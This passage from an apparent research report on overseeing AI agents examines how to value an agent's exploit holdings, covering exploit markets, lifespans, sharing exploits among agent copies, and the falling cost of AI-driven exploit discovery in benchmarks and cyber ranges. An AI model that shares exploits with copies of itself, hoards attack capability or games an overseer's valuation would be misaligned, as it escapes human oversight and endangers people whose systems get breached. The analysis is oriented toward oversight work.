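200 × (T − T²/2) + 5 × (1 − T)

The first term is the adjusted value to the offender, and the second is the adjusted value to Google. The offender's gains decline steadily to zero over the exploit's life. The maximum is at T = 1 − 5/200 = 0.975. The offender pays about $102,400 to use the exploit for 97.5 percent of its life, and Google pays about $219 to learn of it with 2.5 percent of its life left.

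Almost all of the offender's payment comes from the seller's threat to tell Google about the exploit. Under the same rule, the seller would tell Google at once if the offender valued the exploit at $101,250 or less. This offender values it at $150,000 but pays just over that cut-off. Guo and colleagues also test a standard auction in which each buyer pays only for the loss it causes the others. That auction would also leave the exploit usable for nearly its whole life, but it earns the seller $7,667 on average, compared with $79,200 under the best rule. Changing the rules of sale can thus cut the price by about 90 percent while barely changing the buyer's ability to attack.

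The model leaves out the kind of exclusivity that Toropov was selling. It assumes that offenders don't care whether other offenders have the same exploit, so an agency would pay no more to be the only holder than to be one of ten. Real buyers do pay more, probably partly because each additional user makes an early fix more likely. In the model only the seller decides when the defenders find out, but in practice a careless customer can also reveal the exploit to them.

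### When one holder becomes ten

When an exploit spreads from one holder to ten, its price falls for two reasons. The first is that more people can sell it. Pavlovskaia and Belousov found that competition between sellers of similar exploits lowers prices, and Pesoli and colleagues observe that prices can fall when a class of exploit is oversupplied. Competition doesn't reduce a holder's ability to break in. The second reason is that the exploit will probably be fixed sooner, which does reduce what each holder can do with it. An overseer cannot tell from the lower price alone how much of the fall comes from each reason.

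An AI agent can produce the same situation within minutes by sending its finding to copies of itself. For example, the agent with $12,000 in cash and server time and a browser exploit worth $300,000 might share the exploit with nine copies that draw on the same budget. The group's M* would then depend on how the overseer prices the exploit.

| How the overseer prices the exploit | M* for the group |
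|---|---|
| Exclusive price for each of the ten | $3,012,000 |
| Non-exclusive price for each, at Toropov's ratio | $1,012,000 |
| One exclusive price for the whole group | $312,000 |
| $10,000 each, if ten rival sellers drove the price down (illustrative) | $112,000 |

The first figure is too high as a resale value, since nobody can sell exclusive rights ten times. If the copies cooperate, the third figure is the most defensible, because the group can still make one exclusive sale. But that figure, $312,000, is the same as M* before the agent shared anything. If the copies compete as sellers, M* falls by almost two-thirds, even though each of them can now attack.

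How much sharing an exploit increases the capacity for harm depends on how quickly defenders react. Suppose each agent can break into five machines a day, each intrusion has a 1-in-200 chance of alerting the vendor, and the vendor then needs ten days to release a fix. A single agent would average 200 intrusions over 40 days before the alert, then make 50 more before the fix. Ten copies of the agent would also average 200 before the alert, but would reach that number in four days and then make 500 more before the fix. The total rises from 250 to 700, while the exploit's life falls from 50 days to 14. If the fix were instant, sharing would make the harm happen sooner without increasing it.

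The leak of the Hacking Team archive made a Flash exploit free, and more people used it than before. Toropov had charged about $40,000 for each Flash exploit. Within days of the leak, the exploit was in at least three exploit kits, the packaged attack tools that criminals use, according to Virus Bulletin (2015). Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day* reports that one of the kits was spreading ransomware. Adobe had already promised a patch for 8 July.

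Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that a surveillance company's customer was using against selected targets in February 2025. By that summer a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites, where it attacked vulnerable iPhones in any country and searched them for cryptocurrency wallets. The kit worked only on iPhone software released up to December 2023, so its users in 2025 depended on people who had not updated their phones. By then it would have been worth little as a set of zero-days, yet its users attacked more indiscriminately than before. The criminals had different aims from the first user, so wider access explains only part of the change.

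### Exclusivity as a form of power

A good reply to this is that being the only holder is itself a form of power, because anyone else who knows the flaw can protect their own systems against it, use it carelessly until a defender notices, or report it. Hacking Team's chief technology officer accused the exploit seller VUPEN of deliberately "burning" vulnerabilities after a set period to move the market, which put Hacking Team's own operations at risk. Miller suggests that if a buyer takes a researcher's finding without paying, the researcher can make it worthless by publishing it.

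The case of DarkSword, another iPhone exploit chain, supports the reply. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that several surveillance vendors and suspected state-backed groups had used the chain since at least November 2025, against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple's patches then closed all six for every holder, including any who had used the chain sparingly.

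Losing exclusivity can also be expensive. Peter Williams sold Operation Zero eight exploit components stolen from an American defence contractor. He admitted that this cost the contractor $35 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors put the sales at up to $4 million, and the court ordered Williams to forfeit $1.3 million. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber tools* (2026) reports that Operation Zero passed the components on to at least one more unauthorised user. The $35 million is the contractor's commercial loss and does not measure how much less its customers could do with the tools.

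The Coruna kit may have the same origin. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report in which two former employees of the contractor L3Harris said that its hacking division, Trenchant, where Williams had worked, developed at least part of Coruna. If the kit leaked through Williams's sales, which remains speculation, the theft ended the owner's exclusive access and let two other groups attack iPhones.

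The reply is right about power over rivals and about how long an ability lasts, but it does not justify using the price as the measure. The premium in the ratio calculation equals the sales the seller gives up. A buyer could gain much more than that from being the only holder, and the gain depends on who the other holders would be. If the vendor learns of the agent's browser flaw, the agent will soon lose most of its access, but if nine criminal groups learn of it, they and the agent can all keep breaking in until someone notices. Before lowering the agent's M* because the secret has spread, an overseer should therefore find out whether it has reached anyone who will fix the flaw.

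## How long an exploit stays valuable

When a secret spreads, each holder can keep attacking until the vendor ships a fix, so the date of the fix can matter more than the number of holders. Nobody knows that date in advance. A $300,000 entry for the agent's Firefox exploit may be right on the day of discovery and badly wrong three months later. The best evidence on how long exploits last dates from 2017, before AI models searched for flaws on a large scale. Figures from 2026 suggest that many exploits now last much less time.

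### What RAND measured

Ablon and Bogart got their data from a group of exploit developers they code-named BUSBY. They checked which of the group's 207 exploits still relied on secret flaws in March 2016. They estimated lifespans from the 127 exploits with known discovery dates whose flaws had either stayed secret or become public through someone else. The flaws behind 63 of those 127 had become public.

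Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, a method from medical research that includes the time survivors have lasted so far. Half of the exploits were still alive, so an average of only the completed lives would have been too short. A quarter of the exploits became public within 1.51 years, half within 5.07 years and three-quarters within 9.53 years. The mean life was 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. The mean is partly an extrapolation, since the data cover little more than the first ten years of an exploit's life.

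Ablon and Bogart's estimate leaves out 21 exploits whose flaws disappeared when the vendor rewrote the code for other reasons. Exploit developers told the two researchers that such changes ended most of their exploits. The 6.9-year figure therefore measures how long a flaw stays secret, and a holder who needs to attack the newest version of a product may have much less time. The estimate also leaves out 13 exploits for products whose makers had stopped issuing updates. These exploits keep working as long as anyone runs the product.

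BUSBY bought nine of its exploits from outsiders. Code changes removed two, and the other seven became public after an average of 521 days (about 1.4 years). Ablon and Bogart suggest that a group wanting long-lived exploits might do better to develop its own. Seven cases are too few to establish this, and because their discovery dates are missing, their lifespans are counted from when each exploit was finished. Still, it would not be surprising if bought exploits had shorter lives, since the original finder also knows the flaw and may have sold it to others.

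### Why estimates of rediscovery differ

The same study is also often cited as showing that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stockpile in a year. That rate seems to conflict with a mean life of 6.9 years, which implies that a given exploit has a 13.5 percent chance of becoming public within a year.

The 5.7 percent measures losses from a whole stockpile, while the mean life comes from following individual exploits from their discovery. To get the 5.7 percent, Ablon and Bogart divided the period into one-year windows, removed exploits that had become public in earlier windows, and took the median share that became public in each. The stockpile of 192 exploits included those for abandoned products, those that code changes had removed and those of uncertain status, none of which could count as a loss. The share also varied with the length of the window, from under 1 percent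 for 90 days to about 40 percent for the whole 14 years. The owner of a large, mixed stockpile could use the 5.7 percent to plan replacements, but an overseer valuing one new exploit needs the estimate of its life.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates in the records of software makers. Across its dataset of more than 2,600 serious vulnerabilities, at least two independent parties had reported 12.7 percent. The share was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. For Chrome and Android, over 60 percent of the repeat reports came within a month of the first. These figures are revised, because an earlier version counted some duplicates that Google's automated testing system had generated by itself.

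Herr and colleagues attribute much of the difference between their figure and RAND's 5.7 percent to data sources and methods. Their records are of flaws reported to vendors, and the people who report them have often used the same tools on the same code. BUSBY kept its flaws secret, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that private developers look for different flaws and rely more on reading code by hand. An AI agent that searches with a widely available model probably more closely resembles the people who report to vendors, because many others can run the same model on the same software.

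RAND's method also misses anyone who finds a flaw and keeps it secret. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out that critics of government stockpiles worry most about rival agencies secretly finding the same flaws, whereas the study measured how often flaws became public. The study also didn't cover the theft of exploits. If someone else secretly found the same flaw, the agent would still have access but would no longer be the only one who did.

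### From lifespan to value

A simple formula shows how much the lifespan matters. Suppose that an exploit brings its holder a benefit of B dollars a year for as long as it works. Let r be the yearly discount rate, which makes later benefits count for less, and let h be the yearly rate of loss. If the risk of loss is constant, the chance that the exploit still works after t years is e^(−ht). Adding up the discounted benefits over all future time gives

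V = B / (r + h)

If the risk of loss is constant, h is 1 divided by the exploit's mean life in years. Because h is a rate, it can be greater than 1. The chance of loss within one year is 1 − e^(−h).

At a discount rate of 5 percent, an exploit that brings a benefit of $1 million a year is worth about $5.1 million if its mean life is 6.9 years (h = 0.145). The value falls to about $1.3 million if the mean life is 1.4 years, and to about $163,000 if it is 60 days. Mistaking RAND's 5.7 percent for the yearly chance of losing a new exploit would give about $9.1 million, almost 80 percent too high.

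RAND's quartiles provide a test of the constant-risk assumption.

| Share of exploits that had become public | Years in RAND's data | Years under constant risk (h = 0.145) |
|---|---|---|
| One-quarter | 1.51 | 2.0 |
| One-half | 5.07 | 4.8 |
| Three-quarters | 9.53 | 9.6 |

Constant risk fits the data well except in the first year, when about 21 percent of exploits became public instead of the predicted 13.5 percent. Ablon and Bogart's published yearly counts imply a loss rate of about 0.23 in the first year and 0.12 afterwards. Using these two rates raises the value in the example only from $5.1 million to about $5.4 million, so the simple formula is accurate enough for a rough valuation of exploits like BUSBY's.

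The early losses affect how an exploit's value should change with age. Accountants usually write down a machine by a fixed amount each year because it wears out, but an exploit works until someone fixes the flaw. In RAND's data, an exploit that has survived its first year has better prospects than a new one. If it still brings in $1 million a year, the example exploit would be worth about $6.1 million when it is one year old.

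### How contracts share the risk

Buyers cannot know how long an exploit will last, so they often hold back part of the price. The Hacking Team emails contain several such arrangements. Tsyrklevich reports that the company agreed to pay Vitaliy Toropov $20,000 for its first Flash exploit, then $15,000 and $10,000 in later months if Adobe had not patched the flaw. Netragard's contract split any price above $40,000 into one payment of half and two of a quarter, and reduced the total in proportion if a patch came before the last payment. The terms for the Windows exploit that Hacking Team negotiated over but probably never bought were half at the start and the rest over four months.

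Instalments cost the seller of a durable exploit very little. Suppose the buyer pays half at once and a quarter after each of the next two months, so long as the exploit still works. The seller can expect to receive 99 percent of the price if the exploit's mean life is 6.9 years, but only 74 percent if it is 60 days. Sellers who know that a flaw is fragile therefore have a reason to resist such terms. Instalments protect the buyer for only a few months, after which the buyer bears the whole risk that the exploit will stop working.

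Two of Toropov's sales show how poorly a price can predict lifespan. In January 2014 he sold Hacking Team a Flash exploit for $40,000, and Adobe did not learn of the flaw until Hacking Team's archive leaked 18 months later. In April 2015 he sold the company another for $39,000, and Adobe patched that one within a month. Toropov had offered to replace the second exploit if it was patched within two months, provided Hacking Team paid in full in advance. The company insisted on instalments, but he replaced the exploit for free anyway. The replacement also stayed secret until the leak.

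The two prices differed by $1,000, although one exploit lasted about 18 times as long as the other. It is hard to tell from RAND's data which exploits will last longer. Ablon and Bogart tested whether lifespan depended on the type of flaw, the platform, the kind of attack, or whether the source code was public. None of these had a statistically significant effect, though the sample may have been too small to reveal one.

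A holder of several exploits may also lose more than one at a time. Hacking Team worried that two of its Flash exploits were so similar that Adobe would fix both together. Toropov replied that in his experience Adobe never found similar bugs, and he was right in that case. Vendors fixed flaws close to those behind 24 of BUSBY's exploits. By 2016 they had also patched the flaws that 13 of those exploits used, while nine of the 24 were still secret.

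### Many people searching with the same models

AI models can shorten an exploit's life by leading many people to the same flaw at about the same time. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) proposes the term "half-day" for an exploit that the vendor does not know about, in software that AI models search so heavily that buyers must assume the exploit will not last. D'Antoine, who runs the security firm Margin Research, argues that a half-day is worth as much as any other zero-day, but only briefly. She gives no measured lifespans, so her claim is a prediction by someone who works in the trade.

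Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 bugs in Firefox. Any exploit that relied on one of them stopped working against users who installed the release that fixed them. Nobody has said how many private exploits were lost this way, and many of the bugs may never have been useful to an attacker.

Linux maintainers have seen different people find the same bug. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who said in April that the kernel's security list was receiving 5 to 10 reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years before. Most were correct, and every day some reported a bug that someone else had also found with a similar tool, which had "never happened before". On a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026), Clemens Lang described independent groups reporting the same flaw during the embargo, the period when the finder and the maintainers keep it secret while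 they prepare a fix.

The Linux project has since added documentation that requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. If finders comply, such a flaw stops being secret when it is first reported rather than when it is fixed.

Controlled tests suggest that the overlap is large but far from complete. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) compared what several models found in the core of Windows. Their 110 findings included 70 distinct defects, but the models found only 58 of the 228 vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed in that code over the following nine months. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models weaker than the leading ones could rediscover flaws that AI had already found. They could find most of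 these flaws, but not in any single run. Repeated runs helped, and spreading the runs over different models helped more because the models missed different flaws.

Going undetected in one scan is weak evidence that an exploit will stay secret for long, because defenders will run many scans with many models, and the exploit has to go undetected in all of them.

### Evidence on lifespans in 2026

No public study appears to have repeated RAND's work on a private stockpile since AI tools became common. The nearest substitute is *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), which analyses public vulnerability records up to October 2026. The number of newly published records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Between July and October 2026, serious bugs at least ten years old came to light at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of 2025.

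BUSBY's long-lived exploits came from old, serious bugs like these. If the risk of losing a secret flaw has risen in the same proportion, to between 6 and 11 times RAND's rate, the mean life of an exploit would fall from 6.9 years to between about 8 and 14 months, and a benefit of $1 million a year would be worth between $600,000 and $1.1 million. This is only a rough guess, because it assumes that RAND's rate still held in 2025, and because the age of the bug is known for just 2 to 3 percent of records outside the Linux kernel.

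Fixes have not sped up to match. In a sample of 1,417 Zero Day Initiative cases, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Many reported flaws are not fixed quickly, if at all. By November 2026 Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to outside maintainers, who had fixed 165 of the flaws. If these reports stay confidential, an exploit that relies on one of the unfixed flaws is still a zero-day, even though Anthropic and the maintainer both know about the flaw.

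The delay sets a likely minimum for an exploit's life. Even if someone reported the agent's flaw the day the agent found it, the exploit would stay usable for more than three months if the vendor took 100 days to respond. A mean life of 60 days is therefore too short for many products, but it is plausible for browsers, because Chrome's developers fixed reports that credited an AI system in a median of 16 to 26 days. The same type of exploit can have very different lifespans depending on who maintains the software, which RAND's single average does not show.

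### Whether hard-to-find flaws gain value

Vlcek argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that AI makes some exploits more valuable. When everyone searches for flaws with the same few models, a flaw that a simple prompt reveals is worth almost nothing, because everyone finds it. Flaws that the models miss become scarcer and more expensive. Vlcek notes that the highest advertised prices rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to between $7 million and $9 million, although automated tools improved throughout that period. Vlcek wrote this for AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding flaws and benefits if customers believe that public models are not enough.

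The argument about scarcity is sound, but the prices don't show that AI caused the increase. Crowdfense offered up to $7 million for an iPhone chain in 2024, and its maximum was the same in April 2026. Prices rose before the surge in AI-found flaws, and better phone defences could explain the rise. The unchanged maximum suggests either that AI had not yet greatly increased the supply of the most difficult chains or that Crowdfense had not updated its list.

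The claim that some flaws are hard to find again has better support. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) took six bugs associated with Anthropic's Mythos model and gave three other models three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 did best, finding three of the six bugs and succeeding in 5 of its 18 attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. So in May 2026, someone with access to the strongest model could find flaws that people with ordinary access would often miss.

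That advantage may last only months. According to Lbath and colleagues, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, came out four months after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 produced complete exploits in 12 percent of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 percent. A flaw that is hard to find today should keep its scarcity value only until better models are widely available, so an overseer who expects it to stay valuable for a long time should review that estimate after each major model release.

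### A price with a date on it

An exploit's price includes the buyer's guess about how long it will last, so it is a poor guide to what the holder can do immediately. Rearranging the formula gives the implied yearly benefit: B = V × (r + h). For a $300,000 exploit with a mean life of 6.9 years, this is about $58,000 a year. With a mean life of 60 days, it is about $1.8 million a year, or 31 times as much for each day the exploit works. Two exploits can therefore add the same amount to M* even if one gives its holder far more power this week.

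The same problem arises when lifespans shorten. If buyers came to regard Firefox exploits as half-days and cut their offers, the agent's M* would fall, even though the agent could still break into just as many machines that afternoon. An agent that works quickly may need only a few hours, so an overseer should record an exploit's expected lifespan alongside its price.

The price also needs a date and a rule for reducing it over time. RAND found that exploits fail suddenly instead of wearing out, so between checks the overseer could multiply the recorded price by the chance that the exploit still works, e^(−ht), where h is one divided by the exploit's mean life and t is the time since the last check. With a mean life of 60 days, a $300,000 Firefox exploit would count for about $182,000 after 30 days and $67,000 after 90. With a mean life of 6.9 years, it would still count for about $289,000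 after 90 days.

A successful check restores the exploit's full value, at the market price at that time. The Windows kernel study included a similar check, rerunning each test attack on a version of Windows nine months newer than the one in which the models had found the flaw. Such a test shows whether the exploit still works, but not whether someone else has found the same flaw and kept quiet, so it cannot confirm that an exclusive price still applies.

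Once the vendor releases a patch, an exploit can lose almost all its market price while still giving its holder access to many machines. Lbath and colleagues note that Mythos Preview could build browser exploits from public patches within hours, which leaves little reason to pay for one. But in one measurement they cite, even silent automatic updates took 27 days to reach half of 8.4 million vulnerable machines. An overseer who set the exploit's value to zero on the day of the patch, because the agent could no longer sell it, would overlook the millions of machines the agent could still enter.

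## What it costs AI systems to find exploits, and what the results are worth

An agent whose exploit stops working loses little if it can cheaply find another. In 2026, security companies and government testers published several figures for the cost of searching for exploits with AI models, and many are far below the prices on brokers' lists. Comparing these figures requires distinguishing three amounts that people often confuse when they discuss an exploit's worth. The production cost is what someone spends to find the flaw and build the exploit. The price is what a buyer pays for the exploit. The potential loss is the money an attacker could take or destroy with it.

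M* includes only the price. The other two sums can be much larger or smaller, and they change for different reasons.

### Production cost by stage

Pesoli and colleagues, whose five factors for price do not include production cost, calculate that cost separately. They describe a defender's search and add up five stages:

K = G + V + I + R + T

Here G is the cost of generating candidate reports, in which a model flags possible flaws. V is the cost of checking which reports are correct, and I is the cost of showing that an attacker could exploit the flaw. R is the cost of preparing a patch and tests, and T is the cost of the time the software's maintainers spend reviewing and releasing the fix. An agent used to attack the software would avoid R and T, but it would have to turn the flaw into a reliable exploit, which a defender rarely needs.

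Most candidate reports are wrong, so the cost per report is a poor measure of the cost of finding a real vulnerability. If N is the number of reports and a is the share that are real vulnerabilities, each real vulnerability costs (G + V) / (N × a) on average. If a share x of those are exploitable, each exploitable one costs (G + V + I) / (N × a × x) on average.

Anthropic's search with Mythos Preview shows how cost figures can mislead. The company reported that about 1,000 runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced "several dozen" findings. Pesoli and colleagues take this to mean 24 to 48 findings, for an average of at most $417 to $833 each. The run that found the best-known flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the cost of finding the flaw includes the failed runs. The averages above exclude the cost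 of checking the findings, and Anthropic did not say how many were exploitable.

The Firefox search by Claude Opus 4.6 gives a better idea of what it costs to check reports. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, of which 22 described real vulnerabilities, so the share of reports that were correct (a) was 19.6 percent, or about one in five. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that an expert would need half an hour to two hours per report, at $100 to $250 an hour. Checking all 112 would cost $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. At the upper end, the experts' time would cost several times as much as the model did in the Mythos search.

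Anthropic has not published what it cost to find the 22 Firefox vulnerabilities, but a hypothetical example shows how much the cost per result depends on success rates. If generating the reports cost $20,000 and checking them cost $30,000, each vulnerability would have cost about $2,270. If only one in ten was exploitable, and finding out which ones cost another $10,000, each exploitable vulnerability would have cost about $27,000.

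Anthropic also spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to write exploits for the Firefox flaws. Two succeeded, at about $2,000 each. Anthropic cautioned that its example worked only in a test environment with some of the browser's protections removed, and Pesoli and colleagues add that Firefox's other defences would have stopped both exploits. The $2,000 therefore paid for one step towards the kind of exploit chain that Crowdfense lists at $300,000.

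Pesoli and colleagues warn against inferring prices from costs like these, because a buyer of a finished chain also pays for reliability, secrecy and timing. Costs can overstate prices too. A team may spend months on an exploit that few buyers want, because an attacker who can get in with a stolen password has no reason to pay for a zero-day.

### Scoring agents by bounties

Several groups have begun to score AI agents in dollars. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws from 25 real software systems. Each flaw had earned someone a bounty of between $10 and $30,485. Eight agents attempted three tasks for each flaw, with up to three tries at each task. In the detection task, the agent had to find a flaw without a hint and write an attack that worked on the current version of the software but failed on a patched one. In the exploit task, it received a description of the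 flaw and had to attack it. In the patch task, it had to repair the flaw.

The best agent at detection, which used OpenAI's o3 model, succeeded in 5 of 40 tasks. The bounties for those flaws came to $3,720, about thirty times the agent's model charges of about $123. That ratio overstates the return from searching new software, because every system in the test contained a flaw that a person had already found. Someone using an agent on new software would also have to pay for the many searches that find nothing. The ratio also leaves out the researchers' time, which was up to tens of hours to set up a system and its tasks.

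The dollar scores also depend on which vendors pay well. Claude Code and an agent using o4-mini each detected two flaws, but Claude Code's were worth $1,350 and the other agent's were worth $2,400. The larger score does not mean that the second agent could do more damage.

BountyBench puts a dollar value on finding and repairing flaws but not on exploiting them, which is a more serious limitation for a measure of power. Zhang and colleagues explain that the harm from attacks is harder to quantify than the effect on bounty programmes. Agents did much better at exploiting flaws than at detecting them, with a best success rate of 67.5 percent for exploitation. The results also date from May 2025, so they understate what current models can do.

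A results page from another benchmark, SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)*, lists the bounty for each browser-engine flaw beside the cost of the AI's attempt. Seven of the flaws had earned bounties of $7,000 each. The agent spent a total of $98.50 on those seven and solved none of them, so comparing its spending with the $49,000 in bounties would overstate the value of its work.

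### Scoring agents by what they could steal

The potential loss from a software flaw is usually hard to estimate, because it depends on who uses the program and what an intruder would do next. It is easier to estimate for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money without human approval, because a flaw in one can let an attacker withdraw funds directly. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic, used this direct link between flaws and losses to build SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025.

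Each agent gets a simulated copy of the blockchain from before the real attack and has an hour to find the flaw and write a working exploit. Its score is the money it gains, converted to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack. Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Because the models might have read about some of these attacks in training, Xiao and colleagues also tested models on 34 contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, for up to $4.6 million.

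Two contracts account for 92 percent of that $4.6 million. The takings depended mainly on how much money a contract held, and none of the complexity measures that Xiao and colleagues tried correlated meaningfully with them. One flaw in a rich contract can add more to the total than many harder ones in nearly empty contracts. The total is therefore a poor measure of an agent's skill, though a reasonable one of theft.

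Two agents can also take very different amounts of money using the same flaw. On a contract called FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. Opus 4.5 also attacked other pools of money exposed to the same flaw. An overseer who recorded only that both agents knew about the flaw would miss this threefold difference in how much they could take.

SCONE-bench also gives every agent a starting balance of 1,000,000 units of the blockchain's currency. In Ether, that is worth far more than the $10,000 held by the agent in the opening case. Some attacks may need little capital, or an attacker may be able to borrow it. Where an attack does need capital, a poorer agent with the same knowledge could take less money.

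Xiao and colleagues then looked for new flaws, measuring both the cost of the search and how much money the flaws could be used to steal. In October 2025 they ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known vulnerabilities. Both models found the same two flaws, which together yielded $3,694 in simulation. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which would have left an average profit of $109 per flaw.

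The profit was small partly because of timing. One of the flaws would have yielded about $2,500 in October but nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take. A real attacker independently exploited the other flaw four days after the models found it and took about $1,000. In both cases, the amount an agent could have taken with the same knowledge changed over time.

OpenAI's EVMbench also tests agents on smart contracts. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), it contains 120 vulnerabilities from 40 code repositories, which agents must detect, patch or exploit. In the exploit tasks, the grader checks the simulated blockchain for effects of a successful attack, such as a change in account balances. A change in balances is evidence that the attack worked, but it is not an estimate of what anyone would pay for the exploit. In OpenAI's tests of eight models, agents had more trouble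 finding flaws than repairing them or constructing the attack.

### Chrome chains built for rewards

By August 2026, discovery was much less of an obstacle, at least for experts working with agents. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how the security firm XBOW combined three flaws into an exploit that took over a Windows computer when its user opened a web page in Google's Chrome browser. XBOW's researchers directed agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public, and spent roughly $40,000 on the model in six days. Google paid $250,000, the first reward of that size under rules it had introduced in April.

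A buyer that wanted to fix the flaws paid the $250,000, which was about six times the model charges. Crowdfense, a broker, offers up to $1.5 million for a desktop Chrome chain, which would have been about 37 times the charges. Which multiple a seller could get depends on whether they are willing to let someone use the chain in attacks.

The $40,000 covers only the last part of the work and excludes wages, so it is best read as the cost of another chain for a team that already knows how to build one. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that XBOW set itself the challenge in January and that its first full chain took two months. The researchers chose the targets, questioned the agents' results and decided which pieces to join. They also prepared spare components, and needed one because Google knew about a flaw that an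 earlier version of the chain used.

Even so, the saving is large. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a Chrome chain took four people six to nine months. At 160 hours a month and the hourly rates that Pesoli and colleagues use for experts, that labour would have cost $384,000 to $1.44 million. Crowdfense's current maximum would have covered this, but Google's reward would not. With AI, finders can build a chain for the reward alone and still make money, which should draw some of them away from brokers.

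In other AI-assisted work on Chrome, the security company Calif built a chain of five flaws over three months, working part-time with several AI tools. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* reports that Google paid the company $117,000, less than half of XBOW's reward, but does not give the company's costs.

Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* describes a much cheaper case. Mohan Pedhapati of the security firm Hacktron had Claude Opus attack an outdated copy of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. The model cost $2,283 to use, and Pedhapati spent about 20 hours getting it unstuck. The article puts the total cost at about $6,283, which implies that labour made up almost two-thirds. Google's v8CTF programme, which the article uses as a comparison, pays $10,000 for such exploits. This was an n-day exploit, meaning it used already known flaws, so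 the total doesn't include the cost of finding new ones.

### A simulated company for $168

The lowest figure comes from a test of a whole attack. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges to measure how well AI models carry out attacks. Its hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design and build. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. AISI had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own.

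*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of the test, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra needed a median of $429 and 42.6 hours, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind XBOW's chain, failed every attempt.

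The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally restrict the models' use in cyberattacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert someone who then closes the way in, so an attacker cannot simply keep retrying.

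The $168 is what it cost to get into one network, whereas an exploit can work on many. The company did not exist, so nobody was buying the access and there was no potential loss to measure. The nearest price is the $10,000 to $75,000 that i-Soon charged for each email account. If only one in a hundred runs against a real company succeeded, the model charges per success would be about $16,800, still within i-Soon's range. The comparison is loose, since i-Soon's customers were paying for access to people they had chosen and model charges leave out the risk of getting caught.

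The cost per run also depends heavily on the model. The Decoder reports AISI's figures for a range test that used 100 million tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for AI models. The test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the last two models. None of these figures is useful without a success rate, because a cheap run is poor value if the model fails.

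No case in the table has all three sums.

| Case | Production cost | Price or reward | Potential loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview search | At most $417–$833 per finding, before checking | Unknown | Unknown |
| BountyBench, best agent at detection | About $123 in model charges | $3,720 in past bounties | Not measured |
| SCONE-bench search for new flaws, GPT-5 | $3,476 in model charges | None | $3,694, simulated |
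| XBOW's Chrome chain | About $40,000 in model charges | $250,000, paid by Google | Unknown |
| Calif's Chrome chain | Three months of part-time work | $117,000, paid by Google | Unknown |
| Hacktron's exploit for known flaws | About $6,283 with labour | $10,000, reward on offer | Unknown |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | Median of $168 in model charges | None | None, simulated company |

### A stock of exploits and the capacity to produce them

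M* covers only the exploits an agent knows today and leaves out its capacity to produce more. That omission matters a great deal if a new Chrome chain takes six days to produce. It mattered less when a chain took a team of experts half a year, because an agent without one could not get one quickly.

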